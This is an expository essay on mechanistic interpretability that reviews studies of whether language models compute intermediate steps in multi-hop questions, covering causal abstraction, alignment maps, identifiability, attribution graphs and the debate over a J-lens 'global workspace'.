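If a model takes one step after another, each step should appear in its activations before the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions of two, three and four hops. They used only questions for which the model got both the full chain and each individual fact in it right.

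Their readout, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a second prompt, where it takes the place of a word that the model is about to describe. If the model then writes about Italy, the activation presumably contained Italy. The researchers recorded the earliest layer at which this worked for each entity in the chain, both at the end of the question's subject and at the end of the whole question. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

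| Hops | First intermediate step, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the first step appears well before the answer. On three-hop questions, the answer appears slightly after the first step but before the second, which doesn't appear at the subject until layer 7.4 on average. On four-hop questions, the answer appears before the first of the three steps that should lead to it, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion.

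Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely relevant facts at once and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. The wording at the end of the question can also suggest likely answers before the model has worked through the chain, an effect they compare to intuition.

The model may not use an answer that researchers can read from an early layer, though. It might guess "English" for any question that ends by asking for an official language, even if it can recall every fact in the chain. Some of the reasoning may also happen during the Patchscopes readout. When the model describes a country, it may well name the capital, so a readout of "Paris" could come from an activation that encodes only France. Liu and colleagues filtered out some of the noise in early layers, but a filter for irrelevant text wouldn't remove this kind of inference.

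Liu and colleagues also disrupted activations to see which ones the models relied on. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disrupting them at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, disrupting the end of the question had much less effect than disrupting the subject. The early answer may therefore matter most in models that are bad at working through the chain. They couldn't test larger models, and they describe their account of intuition as a hypothesis.

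The finding doesn't contradict the depth test, because that test used two-hop questions, and Liu and colleagues saw no inversion on those either. But it means we can't assume the order holds for longer chains of facts.

### Several candidates at once

Even on two-hop questions, a model may not settle on a single intermediate step. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) gives the example of asking for the first letter of the colour of a banana. In the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, yellow was active, but so were other colours such as brown and green. In later layers the colours faded and the letters became stronger, in roughly the same order as the colours.

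They modelled the second hop as a matrix multiplication,

A₂ = Q A₁

where A₁ lists the logit lens scores of all the possible intermediate steps, A₂ lists the final scores of all the possible answers, and Q is a matrix that depends only on the second question. As an invented example, if yellow, brown and green have scores of 6, 3 and 1 and Q turns each colour into its first letter, then y, b and g get 6, 3 and 1. The model has taken two steps, but it has taken them for three colours at the same time.

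Shalev and colleagues fitted Q on 6,547 questions about the birthplaces of celebrities, with 117 countries as possible intermediate steps. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in the final answer scores on average. These scores predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores at the middle layers did. The same matrices still explained more than 30% of the variance for invented people, for whom there was no correct country.

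The authors note that they didn't test causality, and a shared French direction could produce some of the same correlations. If France and Paris both score highly whenever the activation points in that direction, a linear formula can predict one score from the other. A similar problem could affect their result for telephone calling codes, where the country scores explained 86% of the variance in Llama 2 13B. They predicted only the first digit of the code, which mostly depends on the region of the world, so information about the region might be enough to predict it.

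Rival candidates seem to compete in an example from Wang and Reid, who asked small models which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. One model, Ouro, correctly answered the Italian lira. Over its passes through the layers, Italy went from occupying 177 places in the J-space to 390, while the tempting wrong answer, "euro", fell from 259 to 188. Another model, Huginn, answered "Euro", and words for Italy or its currency appeared in only five places across its 67 layers. This is one question and the researchers only observed the activations, but Huginn's mistake is what we would expect from a model that associates "currency" and "2002" without first identifying the country.

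If models carry several candidates forward, the answer can still depend on an intermediate step, but that step would be a weighted set of animals, with spider usually the strongest, rather than spider alone. This could also explain why some swaps fail. Replacing spider with ant leaves any other eight-legged candidates, such as scorpion, in place, and together they might keep the answer at "8". Researchers could test this by swapping out all the leading candidates at once on prompts where swapping a single pair had failed.

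## Deciding whether the finding describes a mechanism

Researchers can show that a model's answer depends on "spider", and that the step they changed didn't just encode the answer, without knowing which algorithm the model uses. The model might look up one animal's leg count or combine the leg counts of several candidates, and swapping spider for ant could produce "6" either way. To describe a mechanism, researchers would have to trace how the model computes each value and show that this account fits better than the alternatives.

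### The Dallas graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attempts to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The paper's attribution graph is a diagram of a single forward pass. Its nodes are features, which here are learned directions that respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. Its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributes to later ones. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

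The graph includes connections between values, which a J-lens readout does not. However, researchers compute these connections on a stand-in for the model, in which a large dictionary of features imitates the MLPs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the method to the Dallas question in Google's Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of about 2.5 million features over 26 layers. Because the stand-in keeps attention frozen, the graph can show that information about Texas reached the last token, but not why attention moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain the attention patterns.

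*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* treats attribution graphs as hypotheses because they describe a stand-in that may not work the way the model does. The paper tests them by inhibiting or replacing features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling, and reports how steering each group changed the answer to the Dallas question in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These are three of the groups:

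| Group steered | Most likely answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| "western state capitals" | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.4% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |

Steering the "capital city" group made Llama answer "Texas". We would expect this if the model had already identified the state and the intervention stopped it from going on to find the capital. But steering the "Dallas Texas" group still left Austin as the most likely answer. Either the intervention removed only part of the information about Texas, or Llama has another route from Dallas to Austin, such as a memorised link. The graph also contained many groups about other states and their capitals that hardly affected the answer, so a feature can appear in an attribution graph and have little effect on the output.

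### Tokens that seem to name a procedure

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a more tentative finding about algorithms. Qwen 3.6 27B's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, so the J-lens can detect some concepts that would take several tokens in English. Nanda's team noticed four such tokens, which mean roughly "what meaning", "this sentence" and, in two versions, "what does it mean". They appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the team added text that made the meaning clear, these tokens became much less common and the genre appeared earlier. The tokens also appeared in crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles.

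Nanda calls some tokens interpretative meta-tokens because they seem to describe a computation that the model has decided to do. To test this, the team steered against them. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally points out the pun. In one steered completion, it listed the health benefits of eggs instead. Across six prompts with 50 completions each, steering against the meta-tokens made Qwen worse at recognising puns, rhymes and wordplay.

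The evidence is weak in several ways. The team steered as hard as they could while keeping the model coherent, and steering that strong could damage a subtle ability like recognising puns without affecting any specific procedure. Ablating the meta-tokens or steering at any single position had little effect. Nanda accepts that the tokens may only indicate confusion, or be a side effect of the model working out the meaning. Even if the interpretation is right, we know only that Qwen starts a procedure for resolving ambiguity, not what the steps are.

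### What causal abstraction requires

To test a proposed algorithm, researchers need a criterion for when a network carries it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base theirs on causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to corresponding results. In symbols,

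τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables. The equation has to hold for every intervention for which ω is defined.

Networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron, so the translation usually needs an alignment map. This invertible function re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Researchers then test the map with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a base input but set a chosen coordinate to the value it takes on a source input. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same exchange.

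For example, take an algorithm with two inputs, a and b, and one intermediate variable S. It computes S = a + b and then outputs 2S. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and outputs 2h₁ + 2h₂. Neither neuron holds S, so we use the alignment map

φ(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂)

and let its first coordinate stand for S. Let the base input be (2, 3) and the source input (6, 1). The map turns the base activations into (5, −1) and the source activations into (7, 5). Putting the source's 7 in place of the base's 5 gives (7, −1), which corresponds to the activations (3, 4). The network then outputs 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 14, and the algorithm also outputs 14 when S is 7. The same calculation works for any pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%.

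Yet the hidden layer of this network only copies its inputs. The perfect score shows that the output depends on a and b only through their sum, but not that any part of the network computes the sum first. A different algorithm, which computes P = 2a and then outputs P + 2b, also fits perfectly, with P corresponding to the neuron h₁. If we replace the base's h₁ with the source's, the activations become (6, 3) and the network outputs 18. The algorithm also gives 12 + 6 = 18.

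### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is much worse if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
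3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Its layers can hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that real inputs, or earlier interventions of the same kind, can produce.

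The premises are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because an output matrix may prevent some tokens from ever ranking first, but this seems rare in practice. The fourth excludes algorithms that are too long or too large for the network.

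The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since an activation identifies the whole input, the map can calculate the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. The spare neuron preserves the rest of the information. When someone changes the stored value, the inverse of the map can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. For the spider sentence, a map like this could assign the label "spider" to the sentence's activation. If a researcher then replaced the label with "ant", the inverse could return an activation that produces "6", even if the model represented neither animal.

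### Alignments with untrained models

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that researchers would find one by accident. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured their IIA on held-out test examples.

The first experiment used a small network that judges whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stores the two results in a usable form there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

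But for an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in one step, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, because the network does seem to encode the object's identity.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on a task in which the model should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size and reached 100% IIA on untrained models.

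The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't satisfy its last premise. If a model can't do the task but the model and map together do it perfectly, the map must be supplying most of the computation. The same worry applies to probes, and an untrained network is a useful baseline for them too. Intervening on the model doesn't remove the worry, because the map determines what the intervention will be.

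### Rocks and automata

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. A rock, for instance, is in a slightly different physical state at each moment. We could label its states over four seconds "red", "green", "red", "green", and conclude that it implements a traffic light. If Putnam was right, implementing a computation would not distinguish brains from other physical systems.

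Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but reveals the need for a better account of implementation. The labels on the rock describe only what happened, not what the rock would have done if, say, someone had pressed the pedestrian button. On Chalmers's account, as Geiger and colleagues summarise it, a computation's state has several components. A system implements the computation only if it divides into parts that correspond to those components and affect one another in the same pattern. In a 2002 rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects the appeal to what a system would have done. That objection matters less for testing language models, because researchers can carry out the alternative runs.

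The alignments with untrained Pythia models satisfy part of Chalmers's demand, because the network, unlike the rock, responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts. But they don't divide the network into natural parts, since the parts come from the alignment map. Requiring the right response to interventions therefore rules out the rock, but it rules out very little about a network unless we also restrict the map.

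### Restricting the alignment map

The most common restriction is to linear maps, and it helps explain some real results. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in that network, but the algorithm fit after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. For the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps approached perfect IIA only at the end of training, and the maps' IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

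This restriction assumes that models encode the variables of their algorithms linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But they describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction to encode each symbol and its size to encode the symbol's position. A linear map would miss such a variable, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the algorithm. Linear maps can also be too permissive. With linear maps, Sutter and colleagues sometimes found an IIA above the model's accuracy, which suggests that even these maps learned part of the task. A simple linear map was also enough to find a sum in the network that copies a and b.

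Alternatively, researchers can require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned to produce particular names rather than finding a general representation of their order. But the 100% scores also came from new examples, so it matters how the new examples differ from the training examples. This test assumes that a genuine alignment would carry over to the new inputs and that a spurious one would not. A genuine alignment could still fail if the map was trained on too few names to find it, and a spurious one could pass if the new sentences were too similar to the old ones.

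A third option is to penalise complex maps. This assumes that the network's own encoding is simple by the chosen measure of complexity. It also requires deciding how to weigh simplicity against accuracy, for example whether a linear map with 90% IIA is better evidence than an eight-layer map with 100%. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this, and they point out that research on probes never settled the same question.

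We can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the trained network with an untrained one at each level of map complexity. As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler maps became sufficient. By the end, non-linear maps with only one or two layers reached perfect IIA, whereas the untrained model had needed a more complex map. Training must have caused this change, but the change doesn't prove that the model implements the algorithm, because training could make the names and their order easier to access without making the model use the ABAB–ABBA variable.

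Requiring perfect accuracy would also be a mistake. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for comparing pairs, except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly. But the plain algorithm may explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair and therefore answered wrongly. Similarly, if a model represented scorpions as having six legs, we would probably want to describe it as looking up the number of legs and getting one entry wrong.

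### When several explanations fit

Even with sensible restrictions, more than one algorithm can pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another way is to check separately for "a but not b" and "b but not a", and accept either.

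Both of the usual strategies for finding a mechanism gave conflicting explanations of a network that computes XOR. One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Many different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and search the network for its variables. Both of the algorithms tested fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, each at several locations. These explanations conflict because they attribute the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, to different internal steps.

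Large language models are far wider than three neurons, and some of these ambiguities might disappear on richer tasks, where there are more interventions to compare. But a large network also has far more candidate circuits, too many to check. Méloux and colleagues consider two responses. Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each helps them predict or control the network, or they could adopt stricter criteria.

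How much the ambiguity matters depends on the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend describing a result by its equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will. Likewise, ablating a circuit can show that it affects the output on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour is located only there. If two explanations of the spider sentence both predict "6" after the swap, we should report both until we find an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

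*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The method makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour, then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to the other model's. If they are no closer, the two models probably share an algorithm. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

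To test the method, they built transformers by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates, and they made 100 variants of each. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models had high congruity within their families (0.73 and 0.92) and low congruity across them (0.13). This fits earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

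Comparisons like this could rule out some candidates, since a model that differs from every known sorting network probably doesn't sort. But similarity between two unexplained models doesn't show what either one does. The method also requires knowing in advance which components are irrelevant, and it compares representations linearly, so it relies on some of the same assumptions as the explanations it is meant to check.

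### Stating assumptions and uncertainty

Economists usually have to state the assumptions under which their data support a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want the same for research on neural networks. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, to name the strategy that supports it and to list its assumptions. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. For instance, researchers would have to address whether an activation patch might activate a dormant pathway, or whether a causal abstraction search found a real alignment or created one.

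Lin and Liu examined ten prominent papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model, as if it established the causal claim. A larger audit found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could have missed assumptions in the main text. The smaller audit covered the main text, but it used one coder and a sample that Lin and Liu chose deliberately. The audits show that the problem exists in influential research, but they can't establish how common it is.

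Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses a different weakness, which is that many studies report one score from a limited number of trials. The method requires researchers to specify which inputs and interventions the score is supposed to represent, and then gives a range for the true average. In its simplest form, the range after n trials is the observed average plus or minus

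√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, 50 trials give a margin of 19 percentage points, and it takes 738 trials to reduce this to 5 points. That formula is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Asiaee also provides ranges that remain valid when researchers check the results as they come in and stop once they are satisfied, as well as versions that need far fewer trials when the scores vary little.

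The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of trials. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by removing half of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer, then swapped the values of random neurons between two inputs and checked whether the simplified network still agreed with the original. The best simplified network agreed 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reporting either number alone as the network's fidelity would be misleading.

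Asiaee says the method measures a score reliably but can't determine whether the explanation is correct. For example, on the task with Mary and John, five GPT-2 circuits with between 3 and 13 attention heads all restored about 96% or 97% of the correct behaviour. With the more efficient ranges, 102 trials were enough to certify that the largest circuit restored at least 90%, and 110 were enough for the smallest. We can be confident that all five score well, but the scores give us little reason to prefer one account of the mechanism over another.

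### Criteria for a mechanism claim

To count as a description of a mechanism, a finding should meet these criteria:

1. It names the steps and the connections between them. The meta-tokens suggest that Qwen starts to resolve an ambiguity, but not how it does so, and an attribution graph with frozen attention leaves out why information moved from one token to another.
2. Researchers have confirmed it in the model itself. A graph computed on a stand-in is a hypothesis, and the Dallas graph for Llama includes many groups of features that barely affect the answer.
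3. It specifies in advance which alignment maps are allowed, and why the model should encode its variables that way. Without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves it.
4. The same kind of map does clearly worse on an untrained copy of the model. Otherwise the map may be doing the task, as it did for the untrained Pythia models.
5. It holds for inputs that are new in a way that matters. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new.
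6. It has beaten a specific rival on a test where the two predict different results. Two algorithms fitted the XOR network perfectly, and two fitted the network that only copied a and b. The arithmetic swaps on Claude do better here, because a model that multiplies out the brackets has no 21 to replace.
7. It comes with a stated range of inputs and interventions, and a margin of error for that range. The simplified digit network was 99% faithful under mild swaps and 69% faithful under severe ones.
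8. Its authors say which assumptions remain untested and what they would conclude if one of them failed. A study that relies on patching, for example, should say what follows if the patch worked through a dormant direction.

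## The objection that any capable model must contain such steps

A finding can miss most of those criteria and still show that a model uses an intermediate step. Some critics think that even this much was never in doubt. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some questions need steps in sequence. Nobody can look up how many legs the animal has before working out which animal it is.
2. Capable models answer such questions in one forward pass, without writing anything down.
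3. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, so the result of the first step has to pass through it.
4. Models store values in the residual stream as directions.

If all four hold, a model that completes the spider sentence must contain a spider direction, and finding it adds nothing to what we knew from the answer "8".

A self-described AI researcher makes nearly this argument in a comment on consciousness researcher Erik Hoel's essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026). The commenter calls the Anthropic paper a standard interpretability result, arguing that any network that has to chain steps efficiently should keep intermediate values in a readable form and reuse them.

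*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* starts from almost the same premises as this objection but reaches the opposite conclusion. Neel Nanda already suspected that models had a working memory for intermediate values, so he needed less evidence to believe that Anthropic had found one. Both reactions are right only if the premises are certain, in which case the finding is credible but tells us nothing new. Premises that are merely probable make the finding more likely, but researchers still have to check whether it is true.

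### Does the model have to take steps?

The best support for the first premise is that chaining facts requires much less storage than memorising every answer. With 500 people and 20 relations such as "teacher", there are 10,000 single facts, 200,000 two-hop questions and 80 million four-hop questions. A model that can chain facts needs to store only the 10,000 single facts, so if it answers most of the other questions correctly, it is very probably chaining. But this doesn't show that it chains facts for every question. It could easily have memorised the answer to a question as familiar as the one about the spider.

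A model also doesn't have to chain facts one step at a time. As we saw, a single layer can in theory answer multi-hop questions, and a model could get from champagne to Paris by adding two associations in parallel. In Llama 3 8B, researchers could read the answer to a typical four-hop question at an earlier layer than any of the steps that should lead to it.

The second premise depends on what "capable" means. Claude Opus 4.5 got nearly all of Ryan Greenblatt's chained questions right when it could write out its reasoning, but fewer than a third of the two-hop ones when it couldn't. General ability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model performs intermediate steps internally. The objection applies to a given model and type of question only after someone has shown that the model answers such questions correctly without written reasoning, and that shortcuts don't explain its success.

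### Does the step have to be a direction?

The third premise is the strongest, because it follows from the architecture. Anything that one layer computes and a later layer uses passes through the residual stream. But it doesn't follow that "spider" is ever represented in one place. The model could keep one clue at "animal" and another at "webs". A later attention layer could then bring both to "is", where an MLP could convert them directly into a leg count. An MLP also has its own hidden layer, so a value it computes and uses internally never enters the stream.

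The fourth premise is a working assumption with known exceptions, such as the small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector. A search for directions could fail, for example, if a model represents spider as (1, 1) in some contexts and (−1, −1) in others, and ant as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each form equally common. A later layer can tell the animals apart by multiplying the two entries, which gives 1 for spider and −1 for ant. But the average activation is (0, 0) for both animals, so a researcher who compares averages finds no difference. Allowing every possible decoding wouldn't make the premise safe, because with a flexible enough map, a researcher can find the variables of almost any algorithm in a network that solves the task.

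Nanda also makes an exception, in his own version of the argument, for concepts that have only one writer and one reader.

*No Space Like J-Space*, a blog post by thezvi that collects reactions to the paper, lists further blind spots of the Jacobian lens identified by an observer called Antra. The lens can't detect non-linear representations. It also misses anything that slightly shifts the odds of thousands of words without favouring a few, such as a disposition towards a certain style. The researchers averaged its effects over passages of 128 tokens, so circuits that switch on only in longer texts contributed nothing to it. The lens could therefore find none of the steps that the objection requires, even if a model contained all of them.

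### What a capable model could have done instead

Even if we grant the conclusion, most of what we learn from such an experiment can be details that the four premises leave open. We can measure how much we learn from a result as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability we gave it beforehand. If we were 95% sure that a model contained the intermediate step, finding it gives us about 0.07 bits. If the experiment also settles five independent details, each of which we thought as likely as not, those give us 5 bits, nearly 70 times as much. The numbers are invented, and real details are rarely independent.

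Several results from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* are of this kind:

| Result in Claude | What an equally capable model could have done |
|---|---|
| For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout shows 21, then 42, then 49 | Multiply out the brackets and never compute 21 |
| One France vector serves questions about capital, language and continent | Keep a separate version of France for each type of question |
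| Swapping Spanish for French changes the author the model names, but not the language it writes in | Use one representation for both tasks |
| A small part of each probe has most of the effect on the answer | Rely on every part in proportion to its size |

The premises don't settle where in the model a step happens either. One experiment on this didn't depend on the lens. The Anthropic researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. If e_A and e_B are the input vectors for the two names, the blend was

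(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

with α running from 0 to 1. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A.

In early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as α passed a threshold. J-lens readouts start to make sense at the same depth, which suggests that the boundary is in the model and isn't just an artefact of the lens.

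Hoel's deflationary reading is that the model simply commits to an interpretation, as anyone would expect with ambiguous prompts. But it could have committed gradually, or kept a blend of interpretations until the last few layers, so how sharply it commits, and at what depth, are still findings.

The layers may not divide as neatly in other models as in Sonnet 4.5, where the researchers found an early, a middle and a late block by comparing the pattern of similarities among J-lens vectors at different layers. They note that the change is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers exaggerates the change. Nanda's team found a middle section made of two or three overlapping bands in Qwen 3.6 27B. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of a range of open models, in which the three blocks mostly don't appear, and counts this against the paper. It does count against the generality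 of the claim, but if capable models can lack the three blocks, the result in Sonnet 4.5 can't be dismissed as something any capable model must show.

### How many parts of the model share the step

One component could pass a value to another without any other component reading it. To test whether J-lens vectors are read more widely, the Anthropic researchers fed single directions into each layer's MLP and compared the size of its output with the size for random directions. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens vectors was about ten times as large as for random directions. The output for directions written by individual MLP neurons was about the same size as for random ones.

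The researchers also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and faithfully from one token position to another, and selected the best 1%. As a control, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but changes their directions. The heads that best copied the rotated vectors were clearly worse at copying than the heads that best copied the originals.

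Switching off the J-lens heads had a selective effect. In one test, the researchers added a concept such as lightning to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with all heads on and 9% of the time with the J-lens heads off, while switching off random heads did not lower the rate. In ordinary text, switching off the J-lens heads changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

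Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on AI consciousness, raise a good objection to this evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They point out that the lens selects vectors for their effect on the output, so we should expect it to pick out influential vectors even if each affects the output in a different way.

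This probably explains part of the result. It may not explain all of it, because a vector can also affect the output by reaching the output matrix directly through the residual stream, without any MLP amplifying it. J-lens vectors from the first third of the model come from the same formula but were not amplified. That comparison is weak because the lens mostly produces noise in those layers.

Butlin and colleagues conclude that some representations in these models are available for many uses, and that this was neither obvious nor predictable. They are less sure that those representations form a single system. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through separate mechanisms. To settle this, researchers would need to know how a concept gets into the J-space, which the Anthropic paper leaves open.

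### Why the step should look like a word

Even if all four premises are true, they give no reason to expect the spider direction to be related to the word "spider". A model could represent animals in a form unrelated to its output words and translate them into words in its last few layers. Nanda expected the working memory, but was surprised that it can be accessed through effects on output words, and more surprised that even the simpler logit lens works.

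One of his explanations treats the choice of a shared direction as a coordination problem. It hardly matters which direction stands for spider, as long as every part of the model uses the same one. Training examples push that direction in different ways, but many push it slightly towards the direction that makes the model output "spider". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 10,000 updates includes a consistent push of 0.01 towards the word's output direction and a random push of 0.1. The consistent pushes add up to 100, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 0.1 × √10,000, or 10. The shared direction therefore ends up close to the word's output direction, even though each random push was ten times larger than each consistent one.

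The Anthropic researchers suggest that words may be privileged because a language model can only produce words. If so, they predict, models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. They also mention that the reason may be that the models' inputs are mostly words.

A lens made of word vectors can only find words, so Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from the model's true workspace, if it has one. A tokenizer may have separate entries for "Dog", "DOG", "dog" and the French "chien", where the model might use just one concept. The model might also have separate concepts for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, although there are no separate words for these. The evidence therefore shows that some of the model's working concepts lie near word directions, but it doesn't show how many lie elsewhere.

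The same information can also enter the J-space or stay out of it depending on the task. The Anthropic researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict that word, it gave a suitable one ("unacceptable"), but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for adjective appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model needed the grammatical information both times. We could not infer from the four premises that only the second question would bring the name of the part of speech into the J-space, or that a model can track the width of a line without using the J-space.

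### Hoel's charge of triviality

Hoel means a different kind of triviality, and he mainly criticizes the paper's use of a theory of consciousness. Suppose a theory equates consciousness with information available for report, and we test the theory by asking for reports. The prediction and the test then come from the same source, a problem Hoel calls strict dependency, so they can never disagree and the theory can't fail.

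He argues that the Anthropic paper comes close to it. He calls what the J-lens measures "smeared reportability" because it averages over many contexts, which would make the J-space's connection to reporting unsurprising. He adds that the researchers found much of the same structure with the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model would say. They also admit that their boundary between the workspace and the final layers, where the readout becomes the next word, was partly post hoc.

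Some of the paper's results follow largely from how the lens works. When the researchers asked the model to think of an item such as a sport and name it, swapping J-lens vectors put the new item among the five most likely answers 88% of the time. The Anthropic researchers say they expected some such relationship because of how the lens is constructed, and *J-Space* makes the same point. In a follow-up, they split a general vector for each concept into its J-space part and the rest, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part worked 59% of the time, while swapping the rest worked 5% of the time. This result is only slightly less predictable, since we would expect the part made of word vectors to be better at making the model say words.

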